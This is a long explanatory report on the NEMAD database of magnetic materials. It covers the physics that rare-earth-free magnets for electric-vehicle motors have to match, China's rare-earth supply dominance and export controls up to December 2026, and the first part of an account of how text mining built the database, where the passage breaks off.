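# The NEMAD Database and the Search for Rare-Earth-Free Permanent Magnets for Electric Vehicles

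## What an electric-vehicle motor requires of a magnet, and why rare earths meet it

The Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD) contains 67,573 entries on magnetic materials that language models extracted from scientific papers. Its makers, at the University of New Hampshire, hope it will help replace the rare-earth magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and electronics. The rare earths are seventeen metals, the lanthanides plus scandium and yttrium. Magnet makers mostly need four of them. They use neodymium and praseodymium for the bulk of the magnet, and smaller amounts of dysprosium and terbium in magnets that must operate at high temperatures.

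The magnets in electric-vehicle motors are usually neodymium magnets, whose main ingredient is Nd2Fe14B, a compound of neodymium, iron and boron. Masato Sagawa and John Croat discovered the compound independently in 1982, and no later discovery has replaced it. Between 80 and 90% of the electric vehicles sold worldwide have permanent-magnet motors, according to *Selection of Optimal Magnets for Traction Motors to Prevent Demagnetization* (2021). Fischbacher, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Micromagnetics of rare-earth efficient permanent magnets* (2018), report that hybrid and electric vehicles contain an average of 1.25 kg of high-grade magnet each.

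### Reading a hysteresis loop

A permanent magnet, or hard magnet, stays magnetised against an opposing field, whereas the magnetisation of a soft magnet, such as the iron core of a transformer, reverses easily. Measuring a hysteresis loop is the standard way to tell them apart.

An experimenter puts a sample in a magnetic field H and records its magnetisation M, the magnetic moment per unit volume. As the field grows, more of the material lines up with it, until M levels off at the saturation magnetisation Ms. The experimenter then reduces the field to zero. A permanent magnet keeps most of its magnetisation, while a soft magnet loses most of it, and what remains is called the remanence. Next, the experimenter applies a growing field in the opposite direction. The magnetisation holds for a while and then collapses, and the opposing field at which it passes through zero is the coercivity.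 Driving the sample to saturation in reverse, and back again, completes a closed loop on a plot of M against H.

Magnetisation and magnetic field are both measured in amperes per metre, but magnet researchers commonly multiply each by the magnetic constant μ0 (4π × 10⁻⁷ in SI units) and quote the result in tesla. In this form, saturation magnetisation is written Js = μ0Ms.

The energy product comes from a second version of the loop, which shows the flux density B instead of the magnetisation. The two differ by the field itself:

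B = μ0(M + H)

A working magnet operates in the upper left quarter of this curve, where B still points forwards while H points backwards. It does so even when nothing else is nearby, because its own poles create a field inside it that opposes its magnetisation. The energy product is the area of the largest rectangle that fits under the curve in that quarter. Coey (2020), in *Perspective and Prospects for Rare Earth Permanent Magnets*, explains that the product of B and the opposing field, added up over the magnet's volume, equals twice the energy of the field in the space around it. This energy is tiny, and CoeyPoints out that a kilogram of the best neodymium magnet holds less energy than a grain of rice, but maintaining the field takes no power. A higher energy product lets a motor designer get the same field from a smaller, lighter magnet.

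Magnet data sheets list two coercivities. The University of Birmingham's *Magnetic Materials Background 7 Hysteresis* distinguishes the inductive coercivity, the reverse field that brings the flux density B to zero, from the intrinsic coercivity, which brings the magnetisation to zero. B can pass through zero while the material is still fully magnetised, so only the intrinsic coercivity measures how well a magnet withstands reversal. Magnet researchers usually mean the intrinsic coercivity when they write "coercivity".

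### Anisotropy and Curie temperature

In a ferromagnet such as iron, an interaction between neighbouring atoms keeps their magnetic moments parallel. This interaction does not by itself fix the direction in which they point, so a weak field could rotate them all together. Magnetic anisotropy, the energy needed to turn the magnetisation away from a crystal's preferred direction, holds them in place. Cobalt's hexagonal crystals, for example, magnetise easily along the hexagonal axis but only with difficulty across it.

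For a crystal with one such easy axis, tilting the magnetisation away from the axis by an angle θ raises the energy per unit volume, to a first approximation, by K1 sin²θ, where K1 is the anisotropy constant in joules per cubic metre. To reverse, the magnetisation of an ideal small crystal has to pass through θ = 90°, which means crossing an energy barrier of K1 per unit volume. The field just strong enough to make it do so is the anisotropy field, 2K1/Ms in tesla. This field is the upper limit on coercivity, and the coercivity of real magnets is far lower.

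As a ferromagnet heats up, its magnetisation and anisotropy start to decline well before it reaches its Curie temperature, above which it loses its magnetic order altogether. A compound for motors therefore needs a Curie temperature far above the motor's operating temperature.

Many materials have high magnetisation, high anisotropy or a high Curie temperature, but few have all three. Alloys of iron and cobalt have some of the largest magnetisations known, and the University of Birmingham's *Magnetic Materials Background 5 Properties* lists one with 35% cobalt that has a magnetisation of 2.45 T and a Curie temperature of 970 °C. But their common crystal forms are cubic, with several equivalent easy directions, and Chelikowsky, Xia and colleagues note in *AI and Quantum Simulations for the Discovery of Rare Earth Free Magnets* that the anisotropy of these forms is close to zero. Coey observes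 that haematite, the main mineral in rust-coloured iron ore, has ample anisotropy for its magnetisation and that coercivity may be easy to develop in it, but that its magnetisation is so small that the magnet would produce hardly any field. Nd2Fe14B has high magnetisation and high anisotropy, but its Curie temperature is only about 315 °C, against 720 °C for SmCo5, the samarium–cobalt compound behind an older family of rare-earth magnets. SmCo5, however, has a saturation magnetisation of only 1.14 T.

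### How strong a magnet can be, and how much anisotropy it needs

Two short formulas use these properties to assess a compound on paper. The first gives the highest energy product the compound could reach.

The field that a magnet creates inside itself is H = −NM. The demagnetising factor N depends only on shape: it is near 0 for a long needle that is magnetised along its length, 1/3 for a sphere, and near 1 for a thin plate that is magnetised through its thickness. Putting this into the expression for B, with the magnet at saturation, makes the product of B and the opposing field equal to μ0N(1 − N)Ms². That expression is largest when N = 1/2, which gives

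(BH)max = μ0Ms²/4 = Js²/(4μ0)

A block about twice as wide as it is high has roughly the right shape, and Fischbacher and colleagues note that many modern magnets look like this. The formula holds only if the coercivity exceeds Ms/2. At N = 1/2 the magnet's own field equals half its magnetisation, so with a lower coercivity the magnetisation collapses before the magnet reaches its best working point.

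This condition leads to the second formula. Fischbacher and colleagues tighten it in stages. If a magnet could reach the full anisotropy field, a coercivity above Ms/2 would require only K1 > μ0Ms²/4. A thin plate is harder to keep magnetised, since its own field approaches the whole of Ms, and a material that is to work in any shape needs K1 > μ0Ms²/2. Real crystals also have defects, and a defect without anisotropy can cut the coercivity to a quarter of the ideal value. Allowing for that in the original condition gives K1 > μ0Ms². Researchers write this last requirement as a hardness parameter,

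κ = √(μ0K1/Js²)

which should exceed about 1. Coey treats κ as an empirical guide to whether the development of a magnet is feasible, and sorts materials by it: hard above 1, semi-hard between 0.1 and 1, soft below 0.1.

Both formulas depend on Js²/μ0, which is four times the limit on the energy product. A compound's κ is therefore above 1 only when its anisotropy constant is more than four times that limit. Doubling the magnetisation quadruples both the potential energy product and the anisotropy constant required.

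*High coercivity permanent magnets without reliance on scarce elements*, a review by Sepehri-Amin, Bolyachkin and Tang from Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, gives Js = 1.61 T and K1 = 4.9 MJ/m³ for Nd2Fe14B. From these values, the theoretical maximum energy product, Js²/(4μ0), is 516 kJ/m³, in agreement with Coey's 515, and the hardness parameter, √(μ0K1/Js²), is 1.54.

Iron has a larger saturation magnetisation, 2.15 T, and an anisotropy constant of only about 0.05 MJ/m³.

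| Property | Nd2Fe14B | Iron |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation magnetisation, Js | 1.61 T | 2.15 T |
| Anisotropy constant, K1 | 4.9 MJ/m³ | about 0.05 MJ/m³ |
| Curie temperature | 315 °C | 770 °C |
| Upper limit on the energy product | 516 kJ/m³ | 920 kJ/m³ |
| Anisotropy field (ceiling on coercivity) | 7.6 T | about 0.06 T |
| Hardness parameter, κ | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Based on magnetisation alone, iron could make a magnet with an energy product of 920 kJ/m³, nearly twice that of the best magnet on the market. This would require a coercivity above 1.07 T, but iron's anisotropy field, which limits its coercivity, is almost twenty times smaller than that. A search that ranked compounds only by magnetisation and Curie temperature would still put iron ahead of Nd2Fe14B.

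The inputs vary a little between sources, but not enough to change the comparison. The University of Birmingham lists 1.59 T for Nd2Fe14B, which lowers the limit to 503 kJ/m³. Fischbacher and colleagues use 4.3 MJ/m³ in one of their simulations, which lowers κ to 1.44.

Steel compass needles and horseshoe magnets stay magnetized because they are long and thin, which keeps their own demagnetizing field weak. Shape can also provide anisotropy on a microscopic scale, when a material contains aligned needles of a strongly magnetic alloy. But Coey calculates that shape alone cannot raise κ above 0.5 for a single needle, well short of what a material needs to be made into a magnet of any shape.

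### What iron and neodymium each contribute

Iron makes up fourteen of the seventeen atoms in the formula Nd2Fe14B and about 72% of the weight. It supplies most of the magnetisation, and the strong coupling between iron atoms largely sets the Curie temperature. Neodymium, the rare earth, supplies most of the anisotropy. *Calculating the Magnetic Anisotropy of Rare-Earth—Transition-Metal Ferrimagnets* (2018) attributes the large magnetisation of rare-earth magnets in general to the transition metal (iron or cobalt), and their anisotropy, which is far greater than a magnet's shape can provide, to the choice of rare earth.

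Neodymium holds the magnet's magnetisation to one axis through its magnetic electrons, which occupy the 4f shell deep inside the atom and together form a non-spherical cloud. Spin–orbit coupling, a relativistic effect, ties the direction of the atom's magnetic moment firmly to the orientation of this cloud. The neighbouring atoms in the crystal create an electric field in which the cloud has less energy in one orientation than in others. Turning the moment means turning the cloud against that field, which takes a good deal of energy. The neodymium moments are coupled to those of the iron, so the iron's magnetisation has to follow the same axis.

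Iron's magnetic electrons are in the outer 3d shell, where spin–orbit coupling is much weaker than in rare earths, so the moment can turn with little effect on the shape of the electron cloud. Iron still contributes some anisotropy in a crystal with a single easy axis. In hot magnets, the coupling between iron and rare earth weakens, but the rare earth still provides about half of the total anisotropy, even though it makes up a small minority of the atoms.

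Neodymium is hard to replace because removing it from the compound reduces the magnetisation only slightly but removes most of the resistance to reversal. In a substitute, that resistance has to come from the arrangement of the remaining atoms.

### From a compound to a magnet

Saturation magnetisation, anisotropy and Curie temperature are intrinsic properties. They depend on the compound, so any good sample of Nd2Fe14B gives about the same values. Coercivity is extrinsic, because it also depends on the size and alignment of the grains and on what lies between them. Remanence and the energy product are extrinsic too, but in a well-made neodymium magnet they come much closer to their limits than coercivity does.

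A common commercial grade of Nd-Fe-B magnet has an energy product of about 400 kJ/m³, more than three quarters of the theoretical limit, but its coercivity is about 1.2 T, some 15% of the anisotropy field (Li, Sepehri-Amin and colleagues, 2021, *Most frequently asked questions about the coercivity of Nd-Fe-B permanent magnets*). This gap between coercivity and the anisotropy field is called Brown's paradox, and it affects every kind of permanent magnet. Coey's rule of thumb is that a new material usually needs many years of work before its coercivity reaches 20 to 30% of the anisotropy field.

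A magnet's coercivity depends on how it is made as well as on its compound. Makers grind the alloy to a fine powder, line up the particles in a magnetic field, press them and sinter the block at roughly 950 to 1,100 °C. At that stage the coercivity is only 0.8 to 0.9 T. A second heat treatment at 520 to 600 °C raises it by 25 to 30%. The grains are still Nd2Fe14B, but a neodymium-rich liquid has seeped into the boundaries between them and left a continuous layer about 3 nm thick.

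The layer separates the grains only imperfectly. Li and colleagues report that more than 65% of its atoms are iron and cobalt, and that several kinds of measurement indicate it is ferromagnetic. When one grain's magnetization reverses, the layer can therefore pass the reversal on to neighbouring grains. Without isolated grains, even a flawless single crystal of Nd2Fe14B would make a useless magnet, because once the magnetization reversed at any point, nothing would stop the reversal from spreading through the whole crystal.

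Fischbacher and colleagues simulated how much each effect lowers the reversal field. They modelled 64 grains of Nd2Fe14B, about 60 nm across, and added the effects one at a time. The ideal reversal field was 6.7 T. Misalignment of the grains within a cone of 15 degrees lowered it to 4.77 T, and a weakly magnetic boundary layer reduced that by 33%. The grains' own demagnetising fields removed roughly another 0.3 T, and thermal fluctuations removed 0.23 T. This left about 2.6 T, in a model whose grains were far smaller than those of an ordinary sintered magnet. Grain size also has a large effect in practice. Li and colleagues describe sintered magnets with grains of about 1 μm that reached a reversal field of 2 T without dysprosium or terbium.

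Readers of a materials database can compare Curie temperatures from different laboratories because the Curie temperature is a property of the compound. A measured coercivity applies only to the specimen tested, and without the processing details a reader cannot tell whether a low value comes from a poor compound or from a poor microstructure in a good one.

### Heat and opposing fields in a traction motor

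A traction motor, which drives the wheels, usually has magnets inside its rotor. Currents in the coils of the surrounding stator produce a rotating magnetic field, and the rotor turns with it. Part of the torque comes from the magnets and is proportional to their flux. The rest, called reluctance torque, comes from the shape of the rotor's iron. If the magnets lose part of their magnetisation, the magnet torque falls by a corresponding amount.

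The magnets in an electric-vehicle motor have to work at high temperatures. Fischbacher and colleagues give about 450 K (177 °C) for the motor of a hybrid vehicle, Li and colleagues about 160 °C, and Sepehri-Amin and colleagues 150 to 180 °C. Coey allows 160 to 200 °C for cars and trains. Motors don't get this hot on every journey, but their magnets have to withstand these temperatures when they do.

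During ordinary driving, the stator adds a field that opposes that of the magnets. Ameri and Rezapour (2026) explain the process in *Performance Improvement of IPMSM with Sustainable Materials*, a thesis written with Volvo Cars. As the rotor speeds up, the moving magnets induce a growing voltage in the coils. At what is called the base speed, this voltage approaches the maximum that the inverter, the electronics between battery and motor, can supply. To let the motor go faster, the controller adds a current component whose field partly cancels that of the magnets. Motorway speeds depend on this technique, which engineers call field weakening.

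Faults pose a greater risk to the magnets. In an active short circuit, the inverter deliberately connects the motor's phases together, and large currents flow in the coils. The field from these currents can permanently demagnetize the magnets. *Selection of Optimal Magnets for Traction Motors to Prevent Demagnetization* lists hard acceleration and hill climbing as other conditions that risk demagnetization.

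The curve of B against H has a knee that marks the limit of recovery. Above the knee the curve is straight, and the magnet recovers fully when the opposing field is removed, but a magnet pushed below it loses some magnetisation until it is remagnetised. The motor then needs more current for the same torque, the extra current heats the magnets, and hotter magnets demagnetise more easily. Magnet makers have traditionally placed the knee where a magnet loses 10% of its remanence. The 2021 paper recommends 1%, because a 10% loss can make an expensive magnet perform like one several grades cheaper.

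The strength of the opposing field depends on the rotor, the currents and the fault, so the requirement varies from motor to motor. For scale, two commercial grades that the paper examines, made by Arnold and Innuovo, reach the start of the knee at 475 and 496 kA/m, or about 0.6 T, at 180 °C. In a motor that uses either grade, the total opposing field from the magnet's own poles and the coils has to stay below that grade's limit everywhere inside the magnet.

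A plain neodymium magnet falls far short of the coercivity a motor needs at high temperature. Its coercivity falls by 5 to 6% for every 10 °C, according to *Effect of Al-Zn alloy wafer grain boundary diffusion on the magnetism* (2026). If it loses 6% of its room-temperature value with each 10 °C rise, a coercivity of 1.2 T at 20 °C shrinks to about 0.19 T at 160 °C, close to the 0.2 T given by Li and colleagues. The remanence declines far less over the same range, so the coercivity ends up well below half the remanence, and the magnet can no longer deliver its full energy product even before the coils add their field.

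### What dysprosium and terbium add

The established remedy is to replace some of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium, two of the heavier rare earths. Their atoms take neodymium's places in the crystal and raise its anisotropy, which raises the maximum possible coercivity. Li and colleagues report that replacing 30% of the neodymium with dysprosium lifts the coercivity at room temperature to 3.0 T. When coercivity starts this high, its rate of decline with temperature matters less. Fischbacher and colleagues show that magnets with around 10% dysprosium by weight can keep a coercivity of more than 1 T at 450 K.

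Higher anisotropy is only part of the explanation. Sepehri-Amin and colleagues describe a comparison of two sintered magnets with similar grains, one containing 9% dysprosium by weight. The dysprosium raised the coercivity by 2.2 T but the anisotropy field by only 1.7 T, so even if the full increase in anisotropy field had gone into coercivity, 0.5 T would remain unexplained. The extra coercivity came from the boundary layer between the grains, which had taken up some dysprosium. The moments of dysprosium atoms point against those of iron, so the layer became less magnetic and separated the grains better.

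Inside the grains, the same opposition lowers the magnetisation and so the remanence. Dysprosium therefore makes a magnet more resistant to heat but weaker, and it is also scarce and expensive. Manufacturers limit both the weakening and the expense by grain-boundary diffusion. They coat a finished magnet with a dysprosium or terbium compound and heat it at 800 to 1,000 °C for several hours. The metal travels inwards along the grain boundaries and forms a thin shell around each grain, where reversal tends to start, but leaves the core of the grain unchanged. However, in the experiments that Li and colleagues review, diffusing dysprosium into a magnet that initially had none never raised the coercivity above 2.1 T, and in thick magnets the metal hardly reaches the centre.

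The magnets in hybrid-vehicle motors traditionally contained 8 to 10% dysprosium by weight, according to *Development of Heavy-Rare-Earth-Free Hot-Deformed Nd-Fe-B Magnets*, from Japan's science ministry (MEXT). They now need less because engineers cool the motors better, redesign the magnetic circuit and use thicker magnets. The magnets in the motor that Ameri and Rezapour took as their starting point already contained no heavy rare earths, though they still contained neodymium.

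## Trade and industry records: the dependence the researchers want to reduce

The University of New Hampshire announced NEMAD on 3 November 2025. In the university's press release, *UNH Researchers Harness AI to Discover Magnetic Materials*, Potier (2025) described rare earths as expensive, imported and increasingly hard to obtain. Suman Itani, the physics PhD student who led the study, said that discovering sustainable magnetic materials faster would reduce dependence on rare earths, make electric vehicles and renewable-energy systems cheaper, and strengthen the manufacturing base in the United States. Potier also mentioned 25 compounds that the team had picked out as magnetic at high temperatures.

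ScienceDaily, a website that republishes research announcements, reissued the release on 19 February 2026 under a headline about replacing the magnets in electric vehicles. Most of the press coverage dates from then, more than three months after the announcement. Most of the imports come from China, which Potier does not name.

### China's share at each stage

Miners extract and concentrate rare-earth ore, chemical plants separate the mixed rare earths into individual oxides, and other plants turn the oxides into metals and alloys for magnet makers. Separation is difficult because the elements are chemically very similar. Plants have to pass the dissolved ore through a long series of tanks, each of which shifts the mixture only slightly in favour of one element.

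The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, published China's share of each stage in its April 2026 report *Rare earth elements*. The mining and refining figures cover only neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium.

| Stage | China's share of world output, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Mining | 60% |
| Separation and refining | 91% |
| Sintered magnets (electric-vehicle motors, wind turbines) | 94% |
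| Bonded magnets (appliances, small devices) | 80% |

The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that refining became slightly less concentrated between 2023 and 2025 because of new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia.

More recently, Johnston (2026) estimated in *Rare Earths*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary, that China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025, or 69%. Johnston counts the rare earths together, including cheap and plentiful ones such as cerium, so this percentage is not directly comparable with the IEA's 60%. The Chinese figure is also a production quota and leaves out undocumented mining.

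Geology explains only part of this dominance. China has about half of the world's known reserves, well below its share of refining or magnet making. In 2005 it made around half of all sintered magnets, and Japan made nearly all the rest. Japan's share has since fallen to about 5%. The IEA attributes China's rise to deliberate policy: mining quotas that the state gradually concentrated in a few large companies, cheap energy and land, and research grants.

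Dysprosium and terbium, the heavier elements, keep neodymium magnets working in hot motors. Myanmar mined over 40% of the world's supply of them in 2024, mostly in an informal industry in Kachin State that sends its ore across the border to Chinese refineries. Local unrest closed the border at the end of 2024, and it reopened only gradually the following year. The supply of both elements therefore depends on conditions in northern Myanmar as well as on decisions by the Chinese government.

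"Imported" is accurate for the United States, although the country is the second-largest miner of rare earths. American mines, chiefly Mountain Pass in California, produced 51,000 tonnes in 2025. The country is a net exporter of concentrated ore but lacks enough capacity for the later stages of production. Johnston estimates that net imports met 67% of American demand for rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, up from 53% in 2024 but below the 90% or more of earlier years. Between 2021 and 2024, 71% of these imports came from China. Some of the material imported from Malaysia, Japan and Estonia also originated in Chinese mines or plants. These percentages exclude the rare earths inside imported motors, phones and cars, which Johnston describes as a significant amount.

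### The export controls of 2025

China had restricted rare-earth exports before. In 2010 it imposed quotas and licences, and prices rose as much as tenfold for a time. It removed the restrictions after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), China banned exports of rare-earth processing and refining technology in 2023, which makes it harder for other countries to build their own plants.

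On 4 April 2025 the Chinese government began to require export licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, as well as for their compounds and magnets that contain them. Neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in electric-vehicle magnets, were not on the list. Under the rules as written, a magnet without dysprosium or terbium needed no licence, so a carmaker could avoid the controls without giving up rare earths. Some motors already use such magnets, including the one that Ameri and Rezapour took as their starting point.

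Most carmakers had no such magnets ready. China's magnet exports dropped sharply in April and May, and the IEA reports that many carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets. Some ran their plants below capacity or temporarily shut production lines. Exports recovered over the following months, but buyers kept paying a substantial premium for magnets made outside China.

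A second set of controls followed on 9 October 2025. China added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the list, along with equipment for milling, separating and refining rare earths. Under a notice from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, 2025), foreign companies would also need a Chinese permit to ship certain products from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product. This requirement was to start on 1 December.

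Holmium was an important addition because many magnet makers had been reworking their recipes since April to use it in place of dysprosium and terbium. They had found a partial substitute within six months, and China then put it under export controls as well.

The October rules hardly took effect. China suspended them on 7 November 2025, after Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the suspension covered six announcements and would last until 10 November 2026. The New Hampshire release had appeared four days before the suspension, when rare earths were in the news.

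The April controls stayed in force. According to a White House statement quoted in JD Supra's *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items*, China had agreed to issue general licences for the benefit of American users and their suppliers; these licences cover repeated shipments. Johnston wrote in February 2026 that China had begun issuing them to selected exporters.

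### How matters stood in December 2026

On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, the Ministry of Commerce extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the extension as part of a wider pause in trade measures while the two governments negotiate a lasting deal. In early December, the October controls were five weeks from returning unless China extended the suspension again. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter of 1 December, reports that the April 2025 licensing rules for dysprosium, terbium and the other five elements were still in force.

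A separate extension, announced on 24 November, runs to 27 January 2027. As Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains, it covers American purchases of gallium, germanium, antimony, graphite and very hard materials such as those used in cutting tools. It does not cover rare-earth magnets.

Customs records for 2026 show no general shortage of rare-earth magnets. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China exported more of them in the first half of the year than ever before, but held back shipments to the United States and, from January, to Japan. That month, China tightened its controls on exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses, which include rare earths.

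The monthly figures for Japan and the United States support Hsiao's description. News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July* reports that China sent Japan 111 tonnes of magnets in July, 52.2% less than a year earlier, while its total magnet exports fell by only 3.6%. Exports to Japan partly recovered in August to about 212 tonnes, still 17.1% less than a year earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Shipments to the United States were 512 tonnes in August, 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) notes that the decline came shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi in Washington.

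Monthly figures for a single country swing widely, and they can fall because warehouses are full as well as because licences are refused. Still, Japan's supply fell by half while the world total stayed nearly steady, which is hard to explain by demand alone.

Trade in the unprocessed materials has moved differently. In the first ten months of 2026, China exported 8.7% less rare-earth material by weight than a year earlier, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026). In October alone, however, these exports were worth $82 million, 45% more than a year before, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). The same article reports car exports of $19.7 billion that month, about 240 times as much. China therefore gives up very little income when it withholds rare earths in a trade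 dispute.

### How much of the demand comes from electric vehicles

Most rare-earth magnets go into products other than electric vehicles. The IEA estimates that electric-vehicle motors account for 9% of demand for the four magnet elements, up from under 1% in 2015, and expects 18% by 2030. The rest comes from wind turbines, industrial motors, conventional cars and other transport, household appliances and electronics, plus a small share from uses other than magnets, such as ceramics and displays. Total demand has doubled since 2015 to roughly 90,000 tonnes a year. The IEA expects it to pass 120,000 tonnes by 2030 and reach 175,000 by 2050 under present policies. Outside China, electric-vehicle motors should become the largest single use by the mid-2030s.

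A new magnet that worked only in cars would therefore affect only about a tenth of today's demand. A magnet too weak or too heat-sensitive for a car could still replace neodymium magnets in loudspeakers, appliances or pumps, which would free rare earths for the motors that need them.

Estimates of the weight of magnet in each car vary. The IEA gives 2 to 4 kg of neodymium magnet for an electric-vehicle motor. It also calculates that the 57,000 tonnes of magnets China exported in 2025 would be enough for 20 million electric vehicles, or about 2.9 kg each. But 9% of total demand is only about 8,000 tonnes of rare earths, or just under half a kilogram for each of the 17 million electric cars sold in 2024. Rare earths make up a little under a third of a neodymium magnet's weight, so that is roughly 1.5 kg of magnet per car, closer to the 1.25 kg average that Fischbacher and colleagues gave for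 hybrid and electric vehicles. Part of the gap may come from cars whose motors have small magnets or none.

Wind turbines need far more. The same export tonnage would supply 6,400 offshore turbines, at about 8.9 tonnes of magnets per turbine, including nearly 3 tonnes of rare earths. The comparison is rough. For example, it implies 0.9 kg for a conventional car, but the IEA gives a few hundred grams elsewhere in the same report.

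### Would electric vehicles become cheaper?

The records give little support to Itani's hope of cheaper electric vehicles. In its July 2026 outlook, the IEA estimates that rare earths make up about 40% of the cost of a permanent magnet but less than 1% of the value of a vehicle. If rare-earth prices tripled, a car would cost 0.1% more. A carmaker would therefore save little by doing without them.

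Market prices lead to a similar conclusion. Johnston gives an average 2025 price of $69 per kilogram for mixed neodymium and praseodymium oxide, or about $80 per kilogram of the metals it contains. At that price, a motor with 2 to 4 kg of magnet contains $50 to $100 worth of rare earths. If this is 40% of the magnet's cost, the whole magnet costs $125 to $250, which is the most that even a free replacement could take off the price of the car.

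This estimate is too low for magnets with dysprosium or terbium, which cost more per kilogram and have become even more expensive because of the export controls. The IEA found in July that both elements cost around five times as much in Europe as in China. The estimate also uses 2025 prices, and the market is volatile. The mixed oxide averaged $124 in 2022 and $55 in 2024. Even at several times the 2025 price, the magnets would remain a small part of the cost of a car.

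A weaker substitute for rare-earth magnets could make cars more expensive. Strong magnets make motors more efficient, so a car can travel the same distance with a smaller battery. According to the IEA, adding 1 to 2 kg of rare earths to a motor can sharply reduce the 60 to 80 kg of lithium, nickel and cobalt that an electric vehicle needs. A carmaker that switched to a weaker magnet would save a few dozen dollars' worth of neodymium but might have to spend more than that on extra battery cells.

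Wind power involves a similar trade-off. Permanent magnets let turbine makers leave out the gearbox, one of the most common sources of mechanical failure. The price of the magnets has to be weighed against the savings on repairs, which often take place far out at sea.

### Would American manufacturing become stronger?

Shortages cost manufacturers far more than high prices do, so they are a much stronger reason to find a substitute. A carmaker can easily absorb a price increase of $100 per car, but it cannot finish a car whose motor has no magnet. The four magnet elements together are worth only about $6.4 billion a year, but the IEA estimates that full enforcement of China's October controls would put products worth $6.5 trillion a year at risk outside China. The car industry accounts for over $3 trillion of that total, and the United States accounts for over $1.5 trillion across all industries.

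The $6.5 trillion is an upper limit on direct sales losses. The IEA assumed that China would grant no licences, estimated how many products contain rare-earth magnets, and multiplied that number by their full price. A laptop therefore counts as a total loss if the magnets for its speakers are unavailable. In practice, manufacturers would draw on stocks, buy elsewhere or redesign the less demanding parts, and China did eventually license exports under the April controls. The IEA also left out knock-on losses in services that depend on these products, which it thinks could be several times larger. The actual disruption in 2025 was much milder than in either estimate, with some production lines idle for a time.

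A magnet without rare earths would protect American factories from this kind of shortage only if someone outside China made it. China leads in magnet making partly because it has a network of companies that build the furnaces, grinders and presses. The IEA lists the presses that align magnet powder in a magnetic field among the equipment that is hard to buy elsewhere. A sintered magnet made from a new compound would probably need much of the same machinery. Magnet making is also the weakest stage of the projects now planned outside China, which by 2035 would make magnets from only about a third of the rare earths they mine.

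The new compound's ingredients could create another dependence. Cobalt prices rose by around 130% between January 2025 and April 2026, largely because the Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted exports. Almost all the recent growth in refined manganese came from China, according to the IEA. Some experimental manganese magnets also contain gallium, which China banned from sale to the United States and then temporarily allowed. Iron and nitrogen pose no such problem. A database search that excludes only the rare earths would miss these differences, so researchers who want to reduce dependence on one supplier need to check the other elements too.

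### Exposure and substitutes

Customs officers record how many tonnes of magnets cross a border, where they go and what they are worth. From these records an analyst can work out how much a country depends on a supplier, but not whether the buyers could use something else.

Carmakers that ran out of magnets during the 2025 shortage stopped production, which they probably would not have done if an adequate replacement had been available. However, manufacturers design a motor around the strength and heat resistance of a particular magnet and cannot redesign it in a few weeks. The stoppages show that carmakers could not buy a replacement that worked in their existing motors, but leave open whether a suitable compound exists.

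After 2010, Japan's government and industry worked together to use less rare earth material, and the IEA reports that the country's demand is now 30% below its 2010 level. Some of this decline may have come from magnet production moving to China, since Japan's share of the world's sintered magnets fell steeply after 2005. Japan still needs rare-earth magnets, as its difficulties in 2026 show.

Johnston writes that substitutes for rare earths are available for many applications "but generally are less effective". Johnston is describing existing products across all uses, from glass polishing to magnets. The IEA lists three ways manufacturers can reduce demand: using less dysprosium and terbium in existing magnets, replacing one heavy rare earth with a more available one, and developing technologies that need few rare earths or none. The New Hampshire team is working on the third, most ambitious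 option. To judge whether it can succeed, researchers need measurements of many magnetic compounds, and most of those measurements are scattered through decades of scientific papers.

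## Text mining: how NEMAD was built and how reliable its entries are

For decades, researchers have copied magnetic measurements from articles into handbooks and databases by hand. Their collections are reliable but small. MAGNDATA, a hand-made database of magnetic crystal structures, covers about 2,000 materials. In *Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD)*, Itani, Zhang and Zang (2024) consider that number a poor basis for statistical models. Text mining uses a program to do the copying, which yields far more data but also mistakes that a specialist would not make.

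The New Hampshire team wrote two versions of its paper on NEMAD. The first, from September 2024, describes 26,706 entries, and the second, from September 2025, describes 67,573. Most of what is known about how the database works comes from the 2024 version.

### Extraction with phrase patterns

Text mining of magnetic data began before language models were good enough to do it. Court and Cole (2018), in *Auto-generated materials database of Curie and Néel temperatures via semi-supervised relationship extraction*, collected 39,822 records from 68,078 articles. Each record pairs a compound with a Curie or Néel temperature. The Néel temperature is the equivalent of the Curie temperature for an antiferromagnet, a material whose atomic moments are ordered but point in opposing directions and cancel out.

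Their program, ChemDataExtractor, recognises chemical names in a sentence and compares the sentence with patterns written by a programmer. A pattern might consist of a compound, the words "has a Curie temperature of", a number and a unit. The program fails when a sentence departs even slightly from the pattern. For example, Kelly and Cole (2025) report in *A dataset of Curie and Néel temperatures* that it could not read "Tc=30 K" because there are no spaces around the equals sign. It also had trouble with sentences that list three compounds and then three temperatures.

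Court and Cole therefore added Snowball, an algorithm that learns patterns from examples. They worked through 400 articles by hand and noted 870 facts, each made up of a compound, a type of temperature, a value and a unit. Snowball found the sentences that contained these facts, grouped similar sentences together and derived a typical pattern from each group. It gave each pattern a confidence C, the share of its matches that produced the right fact. When a new sentence resembles several patterns, with similarities s between 0 and 1, the confidence in the extracted fact is

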